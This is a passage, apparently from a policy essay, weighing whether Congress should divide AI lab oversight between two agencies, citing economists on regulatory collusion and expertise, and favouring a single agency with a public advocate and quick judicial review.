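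Congress could divide the job between two agencies, so that a lab would have to win over both. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that dividing information among regulators makes it harder for them to collude with an industry. Moss and Carpenter caution that in very complex fields, splitting scarce expertise may leave each agency more dependent on the industry. AI is probably such a field. While the government struggles to staff even one testing center, a single agency with a separate public advocate and quick review by a judge seems more practical than two agencies that both have to ask the labs for help.
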